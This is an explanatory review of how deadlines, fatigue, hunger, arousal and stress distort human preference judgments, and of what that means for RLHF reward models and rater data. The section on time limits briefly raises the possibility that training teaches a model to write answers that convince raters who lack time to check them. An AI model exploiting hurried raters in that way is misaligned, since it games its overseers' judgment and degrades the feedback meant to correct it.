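# Effects of time pressure, emotional arousal and social pressure on elicited human judgments

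## How human judgments are collected and turned into training data

People answer a question differently when they are in a hurry, upset, tired or being watched. Psychologists, economists and survey researchers have studied these effects on elicited judgments for about sixty years. An elicited judgment is an answer a person gives because someone asked for it, such as a choice between two options, a rating or a stated preference. Since the late 2010s these effects have also mattered to AI developers, who collect elicited judgments in bulk and train language models to produce what people judged favourably.

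For example, a rater, meaning a person who judges model outputs for pay or as a user, might compare two chatbot replies to a woman whose partner left the night before and who has not slept. Reply A is plain, with a question about whether anyone is with her and two small suggestions for getting through the day. Reply B is longer and warmer, and it includes a promise that everything will turn out for the best. On a quiet morning with no time limit, the rater might read both replies twice, notice that nobody could honestly make that promise, and pick A. At the end of a long shift, with thirty comparisons left and a deadline in half an hour, the same rater might skim both replies and pick B because it sounds kinder.

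The case is invented, but the record it would leave is standard. In Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, a guide for customers who want to adjust Google's models, a training example consists of a prompt, two responses and a preference label, which marks the response the person preferred. The morning and evening judgments would each produce a label, but neither label would show the hour, the deadline or the rater state (the rater's mood, arousal, attention and tiredness at the time). The strength of the preference is usually lost too. Some early projects had raters use an eight-point scale from "A is far better" to "B is far better", but developers reduced the ratings to A or B before training, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Outsiders cannot easily reconstruct the missing information. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri,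 Choi and colleagues, 2026) points out that the most widely used datasets lack the repeated items and timing data that a check would need.

### From label to reward model to policy

The usual method for turning labels into a trained model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it because nobody can write a formula for a good reply to a distressed stranger, but most people can say which of two replies is better, and find this easier than writing a good one. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) divides the method into three parts: collecting preferences, training a reward model and optimising a policy.

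The model first writes two or more responses to each of a large set of prompts, and raters compare them. Developers want responses from the current model or a closely related one, because other models write differently, and this ties the raters' work to the training schedule. Lambert describes a typical contract with a data vendor as lasting six weeks, with labels arriving in weekly batches and vendors planning their workforces weeks or months ahead. Some of this time pressure may well reach the raters.

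The developers then train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a numerical score. They adjust it until the responses that raters chose tend to score higher than the rejected ones. The developers use these scores in place of raters' judgments because raters could never judge every response that a language model writes during training.

Last comes the policy, which is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability. The policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm raises the probability of whatever scored well. Developers also hold the policy near a reference model, usually the same model as it stood before this stage. In a common version they maximise

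average reward − λ × KL(policy, reference)

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and λ sets the price of moving. Without such a restraint the policy can drift towards strange text that the reward model happens to score highly. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation (DPO), train the policy on the labels without a separate reward model, but they depend on the same labels.

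### The formula that links choices to scores

Reward models get from choices to scores by way of a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Lambert, in *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, calls it the backbone of reward modelling. It reads

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), with sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

where r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two responses. The sigmoid function turns any difference, however large, into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose reply A has a score of 2 and reply B a score of 1. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so A should win 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a difference of 3 gives 95. Training is a search for the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. When a label favours B, to which the current scores gave only a 27% chance, the adjustment brings the two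 scores closer together.

A small extension allows for raters of differing reliability. It multiplies the difference by a parameter β (beta):

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

Setting β to 1 changes nothing. At 0.25, the same pair of replies gives A only 56 wins in 100, and at 0 each reply is equally likely to win. Doubling every score and halving β leaves every probability unchanged, so a β fitted to a single pool of labels can't show whether the raters were fresh or tired. It becomes informative when a developer lets it differ between raters or sessions while they all share one set of scores. A remains the more likely winner as long as β is above zero, so a low β can describe a rater who chooses inconsistently but not one who usually picks the worse reply.

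### What the formula assumes, and how it fails

Both versions assume that each response has one score, which stays the same throughout a rater's shift, and that every label is a noisy reading of that score. Ghafouri and colleagues split this into separate claims that the rater has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling many raters recovers the true signal. They consider these claims a fair approximation when raters agree on what they are judging, hold lasting views, and use an interface that does not distort their answers. Many comparisons between responses that clearly differ in quality probably meet these conditions.

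Lambert is more critical. The usual justification for a single score is a theorem published by von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1947, which shows that a person whose preferences obey a few axioms behaves as if maximising one numerical utility. Lambert argues that essentially none of these axioms holds in RLHF, because preferences drift during and after labelling and shift with context and framing. The two positions are closer than they sound, because the assumption holds well for a choice between a right date and a wrong one but much less well for the choice between the two replies to the distressed woman.

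Random error is the mildest way for the assumption to fail. When a rater's attention lapses or finger slips, the mistake is as likely to favour one reply as the other. The tired rater with β at 0.25 picks A 56% of the time, so ten such labels could easily put B ahead, but ten thousand would put A ahead by roughly 1,200 votes. Averaging therefore recovers the right order but requires more labels, and the gap between the scores will look too small unless the developer also estimates β.

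Systematic error pushes many labels the same way, so collecting more labels does not remove it. Suppose that reply A would normally score 1 point higher than reply B, but a deadline makes soothing text look better and adds 1.5 points to B's score. A now scores 0.5 points lower than B and wins only 38 comparisons in 100. Collecting more labels under the same deadline makes the developer more confident in the wrong order. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, suggest a mechanism of this kind, in which raters with cognitive fatigue may fall back on the rule that longer is better. This is a conjecture drawn from general psychology, but it shows how fatigue could bias labels as well as add random error. A whole pool of raters can also make the same mistakes, as *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*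 (2023) notes.

Raters can also interpret the instructions differently. Ghafouri and colleagues observe that "helpful" means informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another, and actionable to someone else. Each rater may apply their own interpretation with perfect consistency, so asking the same person twice does not reveal the disagreement, and the average rating depends on who was in the pool.

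Both kinds of error presuppose a true value that the label missed. Sometimes there is none.

### Constructed preferences and non-attitudes

A constructed preference is one that a person forms while answering, from whatever is salient at the time. The standard statement of this idea is *The Construction of Preference* (1995), by the psychologist Paul Slovic. Slovic borrows a joke about a baseball umpire who insists that pitches are nothing until he calls them. He reads the evidence as showing that preferences among complex or unfamiliar options similarly do not exist until a person is asked for them.

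In 1973 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic reported an experiment on the floor of the Four Queens Casino in Las Vegas. One bet offered an 11 in 12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1 in 12 chance of losing 24. The other offered a 2 in 12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10 in 12 chance of losing 5. Both are worth 9 chips on average. Participants chose each bet about equally often, and later named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. Of those who had chosen the safer bet, 87% put a higher price on the other. People pay more attention to the odds when choosing and to the sums of money when pricing, so the two questions produced opposite rankings from the same people.

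The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit the finding of preference reversals, but the reversals persisted after they added incentives and controls. Other researchers eventually eliminated them in market experiments with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Inconsistencies in constructed preferences can therefore be corrected, but a rater who looks once at two replies to a stranger has little of that help. Slovic lists time pressure and framing among the things that affect constructed answers.

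A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no view on the question. The idea goes back to the political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed interviews with the same American voters over four years. On a typical policy question, about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in successive interviews some two years apart, compared with the ten expected by chance. The answers to one question, on whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power, fitted a model with two groups, one with perfectly stable opinions and the other answering as if at random. Converse named such answers "non-attitudes" in a 1970 essay, according to the biographical article *Philip Converse*.

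How far this applies to raters is debatable. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that comparing two concrete replies is a more direct task than giving an opinion on federal housing policy, but they also found a rater who scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes. Someone who would pick A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and training on it can be defensible. A non-attitude contains no information about what the person values.

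Non-attitudes and constructed preferences are hard to recognise in a dataset. Non-attitudes tend to split roughly evenly, which looks like a tie between two equally good replies. If all the raters read the distressed woman's message at the end of a shift, their constructed preferences might well lean towards reply B, which would look like agreement.

One possible solution is a statistical model that gives each rater a separate β or adds effects for particular items. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models are available, but argue that developers should treat the cases differently, dropping or downweighting non-attitudes and redesigning the question where people are constructing their answers. Their argument holds at least for β, because a low value in the Bradley-Terry formula fits a distracted rater with a real view and an attentive rater with no view equally well.

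### Where human judgments enter in 2026

Much training now uses no human raters. In mathematics and coding, a program can compare an answer with a known solution or run the code. For open-ended tasks, developers increasingly use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria that a language model scores one by one. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes these alternatives alongside RLHF. Constitutional AI is another approach, in which a model criticises and revises responses according to written rules. Cost is another reason to avoid using raters, and many newcomers rely on model-written feedback or ready-made reward models. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data for the latest models is unknown.

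Human labels are still used, however. *JudgmentBench* (2026) describes preference labels and rubrics as the two dominant forms of supervision where no automatic check exists. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among its post-training material, and Google (2026) still listed it in a training-data summary for Gemini dated July. Automatic checks have taken over many of the questions with a right answer, so more of raters' work now concerns tone, tact and harm, where it is less safe to assume that people have stable preferences.

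Evaluation also relies on a mix of human and automated judgments. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, reports safety results from automated tests, not human evaluation. Anthropic likewise used only automated assessments when it tested Claude Opus 5 for biological risk in July, reasoning that the model did not exceed the capabilities of its stronger Claude Mythos 5. But Arena, which runs a public leaderboard based on people's votes between pairs of answers, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within eight months of starting to sell comparison tests to companies.

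Researchers are also trying to combine human and AI judgments. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) compared 35,613 judgments from 416 human raters on safety tasks with AI judgments of the same items. The combinations tested were, on average, little better than the better of the two sources alone, even though people and models made different mistakes, which should make a combination stronger than either. Raters with AI assistance also corrected the AI's errors less often, even when their overall accuracy rose.

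## How deadlines change what people choose

The rater in the invented example had thirty comparisons left and half an hour to finish them, or about a minute each. A limit like that could add random error to the rater's choices, or systematic error by pushing the rater towards a particular kind of reply. Psychologists have a model of choice that shows how one deadline can cause both at once.

### The drift-diffusion model

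The drift-diffusion model treats a choice between two options as a gradual build-up of noisy evidence. A running total starts at zero, and each moment of reading or looking moves it up a little if the evidence favors option A, or down if it favors option B. The person chooses A if the total reaches the upper boundary, +b, first, and B if it reaches the lower boundary, −b, first.

The drift, v, is the average movement of the total per unit of time. A positive drift means the evidence tends to favour A, and a larger one means the difference is easier to see. Random noise (by convention, with a variance of 1 per unit of time) makes the total wander, so it sometimes hits the wrong boundary. The height of the boundaries, b, is how much evidence the person waits for before answering. A deadline forces people to set b lower than they could with more time.

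With no lean towards either option at the start, the model gives

P(better option) = sigmoid(2bv)

mean time to answer = (b / v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Suppose that v is 0.5. With b at 1, the person picks the better option with probability 0.73 and takes about 0.92 units of time on average. Cutting b to 0.5 lowers the probability to 0.62 and the mean time to about 0.24. The person has given up 11 percentage points of accuracy and saved almost three quarters of the time, which may look like a good bargain to someone paid by the task. When one option is obviously better the cost is smaller still. At a drift of 3, the same cut lowers the chance of the better choice from 99.8% to 95%.

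The first formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry formula used in reward models. If the drift is proportional to the difference between two replies' scores, then halving b has the same effect as halving β, the parameter for a rater's reliability. A deadline that only lowered the boundaries would therefore add only random error.

But many people don't start from zero. A rater who generally likes longer replies might begin each comparison with the total slightly towards the longer one. If two replies are equally good, so that v is 0, and the stating point is 0.1 above the middle, the favoured reply wins 55% of the time at b = 1 and 60% of the time at b = 0.5. The same head start has a larger effect when b is smaller because the total has less far to move.

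A lean can also outweigh the evidence. If z is the starting point, the general formula is

P(A) = (1 − e^(−2v(b + z))) / (1 − e^(−4bv))

Suppose A is the better reply, v is again 0.5, and the rater starts 0.3 below the middle, on B's side, so that z is −0.3 at any boundary height. A wins 58% of the time at b = 1 but only 29% at b = 0.5. The rater's tastes and the two replies haven't changed, but with the lower boundaries the rater usually picks the worse reply, which is a systematic error.

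Couto, van Maanen and Lebreton (2020, *Investigating the origin and consequences of endogenous default options*) looked for leans of this kind in choices between safe and risky lotteries. They asked people to be thoughtful, fast, or both, and separately varied which type of lottery was usually more attractive. People had a natural preference for certain types of option, which acted like a lean. They also increasingly repeated their own most frequent choice as the session went on, although this may have come from a separate process rather than a shifted starting point. Both effects could matter for a rater who has already picked the longer reply many times in a session.

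### Framing under a one-second limit

A deadline may also change which evidence a person takes in, which would alter the drift itself. Much of the research on this question concerns framing effects, in which people answer differently because the same options are described in different words. Guo, Trueblood and Diederich (2017) reported that a time limit made framing effects larger. Roberts, Teoh and Hutcherson (2021), in *Time to Pay Attention?*, repeated the experiment with undergraduates in Toronto and tracked where the students looked.

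In each trial, participants received some points, say 60, and chose between a gamble and a sure outcome. The gamble was to keep or lose all 60. The sure outcome was worth the same on average and was described as either "keep 15 points" or "lose 45 points", which both leave 15 points. Participants had one second to choose in half of the blocks and unlimited time in the others.

Without a time limit, participants gambled on 52% of trials with the "keep" wording and 64% with the "lose" wording. With the limit, the rates were 34% and 64%. The gap grew from 12 to 30 percentage points entirely because hurried participants took the sure gain more often in the "keep" trials.

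A popular explanation is that people have two systems for making decisions. A fast, emotional system responds well to "keep" and badly to "lose", and a slower, reasoning system can recognize that the two descriptions are equivalent. In this account, a deadline forces a choice before reasoning can correct the emotional response. Roberts and colleagues argue that attention may be enough to explain the result. Under time pressure, participants decided after a single fixation (one spell of looking at one option) on 54.4% of trials, compared with 11.7% without a time limit. People who had looked at only one option usually chose it.

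The wording also affected which option participants looked at first. The options appeared as pie charts, with one shade of grey for points kept and another for points lost, so participants could notice a solid disc in the "keep" shade in their peripheral vision. On "keep" trials, the share of first looks that went to the gamble fell from 42% without a time limit to 32% with one. On "lose" trials, the limit barely changed first looks or choices. This match between first looks and choices is good evidence for the attention account. The two-systems account could also fit these results if reasoning starts later for gains than for losses, but its defenders would have to explain why it does.

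When hurried participants looked at both options, they tended to choose the second. Roberts and colleagues interpret this as satisficing, or accepting the first option that seems good enough. Participants who saw a decent first option took it, while those who saw a poor one moved on and usually took the other. The exception was a sure loss, whose size did not affect whether people kept looking.

The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and their preregistered prediction that looking early at the sure option would strengthen the effect of its wording failed. Eye tracking also leaves it unclear whether looking at an option first influences the choice, because people may look first at whatever they are already inclined to choose. *Attentional priorities drive effects of time pressure on altruistic choice* (Teoh, Yao and colleagues, 2020) provides some causal evidence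 from a task about sharing money. Making participants look at the other person's payoff instead of their own increased their generosity, but only under time pressure.

The effect of time limits is less clear in tasks that rely on text. Roberts and colleagues note that time limits have increased framing effects in studies that used pictures and have sometimes reduced them in studies that relied more on text. If quick emotional reactions to words like "lose" caused the effect, it is unclear why printing more words would reverse it. The attention account is consistent with both results, because people can take in a grey disc at a glance but not a paragraph. It would be more convincing, though, if it could predict the direction of the effect in a new task beforehand. Roberts and colleagues also do not rule out a role for two systems, and suggest that deliberate reasoning might select the strategy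 of looking at less.

In a follow-up, *How Time Pressure Amplifies Framing Effects in Risky Decision-Making*, Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave nearly the same task to students in China. In their first experiment, with 26 participants, the effect was much larger and appeared with both wordings.

| Share of trials on which people gambled | No limit | One-second limit |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts and colleagues, "keep" wording | 52% | 34% |
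| Roberts and colleagues, "lose" wording | 64% | 64% |
| Gong and colleagues, "keep" wording | 36% | 11% |
| Gong and colleagues, "lose" wording | 49% | 85% |

The size of this effect is somewhat uncertain. Gong and colleagues report an unhurried gambling rate of 49% for the "lose" wording in one analysis, but 57% and 69% for the two screen layouts that made up those trials in another, and these figures can't all be right. In both studies, feedback also differed between the conditions. Unhurried participants saw their winnings after each choice, while hurried participants saw a message only when they were late. Roberts and colleagues note that earlier experiments found the same pattern with identical feedback in both conditions, so this difference probably doesn't explain the whole effect.

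In their second experiment, with 24 participants, Gong and colleagues showed one option half a second before the other. The deadline no longer had a statistically clear effect on framing (p = 0.10), though a sample this small could easily miss one. The order of the options mattered more. With the "lose" wording, hurried participants gambled on 71% of trials when the gamble appeared first and 53% when the sure loss appeared first. A deadline can therefore strengthen the influence of a minor detail, such as which option a person sees first.

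If something similar happens in rating work, a hurried rater might read the opening of the warm reply to the distressed woman, find it good enough and choose it before reaching the promise that everything will turn out for the best. This could happen without the rater feeling any strong emotion. The start of a reply would then get more weight than the rest, although nobody in these experiments had to read anything longer than a few words.

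### Caution, generosity and moral judgment

Research on risk suggests that time pressure doesn't shift people's choices in a consistent direction, which makes its effect hard for a developer to correct for. In *How Does Time Pressure Influence Risk Preferences?*, Belli and colleagues (2024) combined 213 effects from 83 papers, with 65,574 respondents in total. Time pressure made people more willing to take risks in 38.5% of the effects and less willing in 61.5%.

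Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the tasks, so a result from one task is a poor guide to the next. Belli and colleagues found that hurry pushed people more towards caution when they read a description of the risk than when they learned about it from experience, and also when the outcomes were losses. The finding about losses conflicts with the one-second experiments, in which hurried people facing a loss gambled as often as before or far more often. Perhaps many of the pooled studies compared real losses with real gains instead of describing one outcome in two ways.

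Claims that time pressure makes people more generous have held up less well. In 2012 Rand, Greene and Nowak reported that people contributed more to a common pot when they had to decide quickly, and proposed that cooperation is intuitive because it is usually advantageous in everyday life. *Registered Replication Report* (2017) combined 21 replications of one of their experiments, in which four anonymous players each decide how much to contribute. The hurried group contributed 8.6 percentage points more than the comparison group in the original data, but 0.37 points less in the replications, a difference close to zero.

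The replications also show how the original result might have arisen. Of the people assigned to decide quickly, 65.9% missed the time limit, while 7.5% of those told to wait answered too early. When the replicators excluded everyone who had not complied, as the original analysis did, a difference of 10.37 points appeared. For example, suppose that half of all players are quick and contribute 80% of their money, the other half are slow and contribute 40%, and a deadline changes nobody's contribution. Both groups average 60%. If the slow players in the hurried group are excluded for missing the limit, that group's average rises to 80%, while the average of the group told to wait stays at 60%. A labelling platform that discards late answers could produce the same false effect, and its dataset would over-represent the preferences of people who answer quickly.

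The idea that people cooperate intuitively still has some support. Cone and Rand (2014), in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas*, found that time pressure increased contributions when they presented the game as a competition, but not under its standard description. *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) reported more cooperation under time pressure in an experiment designed to prevent missed deadlines. It also noted that none of the 12 earlier experiments by groups unconnected with the original team had found a positive effect. Others have suspected that the usual ten-second limit is too lenient, since participants can think about the game while they read the instructions. When *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016) tested a stricter limit that included time spent reading the instructions, cooperation fell.

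Moral judgments under time pressure seem no more predictable. According to *The influence of self-relevance under time pressure on moral decision-making*, dual-process theory predicts that hurried people will follow rules such as "do no harm" more often, because they lack time to add up consequences. Several earlier experiments, most of them small, supported this prediction. In *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making*, Tinghög, Andersson and colleagues (2016) ran larger tests with over 1,400 people in Sweden, Austria and the United States. Participants judged four dilemmas, including whether to divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one worker instead of five, and decided how much money to give to charities. Time pressure affected neither the judgments nor the giving.

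An average effect of zero can hide changes in individuals, though. Teoh and colleagues had 60 people accept or reject splits of money between themselves and an anonymous partner, with either 1.5 or 10 seconds for each decision. The share of generous choices was slightly lower under the short limit (36.5% against 41.1%), but this gap disappeared when they repeated the experiment with two new groups. They again found, however, that people who were especially selfish or especially generous under the short limit became less so with more time. Teoh and colleagues attribute this to attention, because hurried people looked early at whichever payoff mattered more to them, and those who looked first at their own payoff chose less generously.

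This kind of error could make raters seem to disagree more than they do without changing the average label. A developer who corrected everyone's labels in the same direction would make some raters' labels worse.

### Time limits in rating work

Bloomberg reported in 2023 that contractors who checked answers from Google's Bard chatbot sometimes had as little as three minutes for each. That is far longer than the one-second limits used in the laboratory, but a contractor may have to read several hundred words and look up the facts in them, while a laboratory participant only has to glance at two pie charts. The most comparable experiments come from other kinds of labelling, and some of their results are encouraging.

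Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016), in *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, asked online workers whether documents were relevant to a search query and compared their answers with those of expert editors. Workers with a time limit agreed with the editors more than workers without one, and agreement was highest with 25 to 30 seconds per document. A limit may keep people from losing focus or reading more than they need. This task had expert answers to measure quality against, but a choice between two sympathetic replies often has no such standard. A limit that brings workers closer to the experts on relevance might still change which reply they find kinder.

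Very short time limits do cause mistakes. In *Towards Fair Pay and Equal Work*, Lim, Larson and colleagues (2025) showed three groups of ten online workers pictures of ten dog breeds for 0.1, 1 or 2.5 seconds. Average accuracy was 88%, 98% and 96%, respectively. Boredom may explain the slight drop at 2.5 seconds, since workers could not answer until the picture disappeared and some complained about the wait.

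Voting removed most of the errors caused by short deadlines. When Lim and colleagues sampled three workers and kept only the pictures on which a two-thirds majority agreed, the labels were over 99% correct even for the 0.1-second group. But only about 161 of the 250 pictures met this threshold in that group, compared with 212 in the one-second group. Voting worked here because hurried workers made different mistakes. It would not correct a bias they all shared, and filtering for agreement could make a biased dataset look more accurate than it is.

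Developers sometimes use workers' speed to judge the quality of their labels, but this has limits. Venanzi, Guiver and colleagues (2015), in *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems*, studied workers who matched names in news articles to database entries. Workers who were unusually fast or slow across the whole job tended to give poorer labels. Within single tasks, slower answers were better for some items, worse for others and no different for the rest.

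In the drift-diffusion model, a person chooses after gathering a fixed amount of evidence, which takes longer when the options are close. Researchers can therefore use response times to estimate how strong a preference is, and a slow answer often means the question was hard. Lim and colleagues found this pattern in an older image-labelling dataset without time limits, in which 2,425 workers spent longer on the pictures they got wrong and only 118 spent longer on those they got right. The link between slow answers and errors is not a good reason to set a deadline, because a hard question can cause both.

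Time pressure has a further effect when raters can see an AI's opinion. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second timer and blurred after 7.5 seconds, though the experts could still answer after time ran out.

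Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance on the AI as

reliance = |final − first| / (|final − first| + |final − AI|)

where "first" is the expert's own earlier estimate. An expert who first said 40%, saw an AI estimate of 60% and settled on 50% would score 0.5. Average reliance rose from 0.49 without the timer to 0.55 with it. The AI was badly wrong on many of the images, so greater reliance was not always wise.

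Rosbach and colleagues had also expected the timer to increase confirmation bias, the tendency to accept advice that agrees with one's earlier view. They measured it by how much the distance between the expert's final answer and the AI's estimate grew as the expert's first answer got further from that estimate. This slope fell from 0.65 to 0.56 under time pressure, and they concluded that the bias had weakened. But the slope would also fall if hurried experts moved further towards every AI estimate, without treating agreeable advice any differently. An expert who always moved 35% of the way would produce a slope of about 0.65, and one who always moved 44% of the way would produce about 0.56. The researchers ran a second analysis to rule out a fixed habit like this, but did not run it separately for hurried and unhurried answers, so the safest conclusion is that hurried experts moved closer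 to the AI's estimates.

A larger experiment, reported in 2025 in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, found the same tendency in a different task. Its 130 participants judged whether two photographs showed the same person, saw a face recognition system's answer, and then gave a final answer. They changed their minds on 17.7% of trials under high time pressure and 14.8% under low pressure. In this experiment, the system's advice improved accuracy more under high time pressure.

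Following an AI more closely under a deadline can therefore make labels better or worse, depending on how good the AI is, but it makes them less independent either way. This matters when people are asked to judge in order to catch the AI's mistakes, and Shi and colleagues found that raters with AI assistance corrected fewer of them. Training could make the problem worse if it teaches a model to write answers that convince people who lack the time to check.

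## How hunger, desire, anger and stress change judgments

A hurried rater can pick the warmer reply to the distressed woman without feeling much. Strong feelings are a separate problem, which affects the woman and may also affect a rater who has spent the morning labelling violent posts. In most research on such feelings, people judged snacks, sex or money, so applying the findings to raters takes some guesswork.

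### The hot-cold empathy gap

In 1996 the behavioral economist George Loewenstein described what he called visceral states, such as hunger, thirst, pain, sexual arousal and drug craving. These states can change what a person wants within minutes. Someone feeling a strong drive or emotion is in a hot state, and someone calm is in a cold state. Loewenstein argued that people in either state have trouble predicting or understanding what they would want in the other, a failure he called the hot-cold empathy gap.

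According to *Thinking about Feeling* (Nordgren, 2007), people don't fully believe in the power of hunger once it has passed, because they can't bring back the sensation. They can still recall why they were hungry, and even that they had never been hungrier.

The most familiar cases involve people predicting their own behaviour. In a 1984 study that Nordgren cites, most of the pregnant women who planned to give birth without anaesthesia changed their minds once labour began. Women who already had children misjudged the pain just as often, so experience doesn't seem to correct the error. People also misjudge what they will want once a feeling has passed, as when a hungry shopper buys too much food.

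People make similar mistakes about their own past. Nordgren had 40 students in Amsterdam take a memory test with one arm in ice water, and later told them all that they had done badly. After a ten-minute break, the students explained their scores. Half did so with an arm back in the ice water, and they rated the influence of the cold at 5.40 on a seven-point scale. The other half, with an arm in room-temperature water, rated it at 4.42 and put more of the blame on themselves. The cold had hurt performance, since students in a pain-free comparison group remembered more digits (6.40 against 5.54). But the experiment can't show which group gave the cold the right weight.

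Judging another person is even harder, because the judge may never have been in that person's situation. In another of Nordgren's experiments, 102 students read about a mother who had been up most of the night with a teething baby and shouted racial insults at a cashier over five missing cents. Students who had just spent 20 minutes memorising long numbers rated her behaviour at 2.73 out of 7, compared with 2.02 for students who had done a much easier version of the task. A third group did the easy version but tried to judge as if they were tired. Their average was 2.11, so imagining tiredness made almost no difference.

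In a later experiment with 149 students, tired people were more lenient toward the mother but not toward a man who wolfed down four cheeseburgers, while hungry people were more lenient toward the man but not the mother. If any kind of arousal increased leniency, both groups should have been more lenient toward both characters, so understanding someone seems to depend on sharing that person's particular state.

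### Projection bias

In 2003 Loewenstein and two other economists, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin, turned this idea into a formula. They assumed that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how far. Projection bias is the resulting error, in which people predict future tastes as if they lay closer to present tastes than they will:

predicted utility = (1 − α) × utility in the future state + α × utility in the present state

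Utility here is a number for how much a person values something, and α (alpha) is the strength of the bias. When α is 0, the person predicts perfectly, and when it is 1, the person assumes nothing will change.

Suppose α is 0.5 and a snack is worth 10 to a person when hungry and 2 just after eating. After lunch, the person predicts that the snack will be worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6 when they are next hungry, which is 4 too low. When hungry, they predict that it will also be worth 6 after a meal, which is 4 too high.

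Whether the error changes a decision depends on the alternative. If the alternative is fruit worth 7 whether the person is hungry or full, someone who has just eaten will order the fruit for a hungry afternoon and then wish they had ordered the snack. If the fruit is worth only 5, someone who has just eaten orders correctly, but a hungry person mistakenly orders the snack for a time when the fruit would be better.

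### Choosing next week's snack

In *Predicting Hunger*, Read and van Leeuwen (1998) offered 200 employees in Amsterdam a free snack, to arrive a week later either just after lunch or late in the afternoon. The employees chose in advance, also at one of those two times of day, between healthy snacks (apples and bananas) and unhealthy ones (such as chocolate bars and crisps). When the researchers brought the snacks, they let everyone choose again.

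| Time of advance choice | Time of delivery | Unhealthy, chosen in advance | Unhealthy, chosen on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late afternoon (hungry) | Late afternoon (hungry) | 78% | 92% |
| After lunch (full) | Late afternoon (hungry) | 56% | 88% |
| Late afternoon (hungry) | After lunch (full) | 44% | 82% |
| After lunch (full) | After lunch (full) | 26% | 70% |

The advance choices fit the formula well, although some of the paper's figures for them differ by about two points. In the researchers' statistical model, future hunger raised the share of unhealthy choices by 32 percentage points, and hunger at the time of asking raised it by 19. If choices rise in proportion to predicted utility, α is about 19 / (19 + 32), or 0.37. The two effects were not reliably different in size, so an α of 0.5 is also plausible.

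The last column also shows that people who were hungry both times chose more unhealthy snacks on the day than in advance, as did people who were full both times. Read and van Leeuwen don't count this as an empathy gap, because these people could predict their future state from their present one. They compare these people to smokers who promise to quit after one last cigarette. A person may know exactly what they will want next week and still hope to choose otherwise, so changing their mind doesn't always mean they predicted wrongly.

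The experiment's main weakness is that it used time of day as a proxy for hunger. People may differ between lunch and late afternoon in other ways, including how tired they are.

The evidence that thirst changes people's choices for the next day is weaker. In an earlier study by Kramer and colleagues, only 21% of adults who had just eaten pretzels wanted pretzels the next day instead of water, compared with 66% of adults who had eaten none. But the pretzel eaters answered in a laboratory and the others answered after a lecture, and each group had only about 30 people. Mazachowsky, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *"These pretzels are making me thirsty" so I'll have water tomorrow*, randomly assigned 198 students to eat pretzels or sit quietly in the same laboratory. Pretzels were the next-day choice of 20% of the pretzel eaters and 21% of the others.

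Mazachowsky and colleagues call this a partial replication because thirstier students were more likely to choose water, whichever group they were in. This is weaker evidence than a difference between the groups would have been, because people who are often thirsty may simply know that they will want water tomorrow. Students were also more likely to choose water when the experimenter mentioned it first (86%) than when it came second (73.5%).

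### Sexual arousal

*The Heat of the Moment* (Ariely and Loewenstein, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on hot states. They recruited 35 male Berkeley students, who answered questions about sex on a laptop using a scale from 0 (no) to 100 (yes). The main comparison covers the 24 who answered both in their normal state and while masturbating to erotic pictures, at least a day apart.

Arousal changed many of the answers substantially. When asked whether they would always use a condom with a new partner whose sexual history they didn't know, the students averaged 88 in their normal state and 69 when aroused. Their average for whether they would keep trying to have sex after a date said no rose from 20 to 45. But they were equally sure in both states (92) that a woman can become pregnant even if the man withdraws. Arousal seems to have made the students care less about risks they still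 knew about.

These are answers to hypothetical questions from a small group of young male students, who reported their own arousal and took part unsupervised. Ariely and Loewenstein suspect that the aroused answers better predict what people do when aroused, but they didn't observe behaviour, so they couldn't check. Arousal might also have made the students more willing to admit to things. The researchers doubt this, because answers to embarrassing questions changed about as much as answers to the other questions.

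Imhoff and Schmidt, in *Sexual Disinhibition under Sexual Arousal*, raised another possibility, that some of the aroused students stopped paying attention and clicked at random. The students had to switch between the pictures, the questions and a gauge of their arousal, all with one hand. Across the questions where the original study expected an increase, the average answer was 36 in the normal state and 53 when aroused. Random clicking would also have moved the answers towards the middle of the scale.

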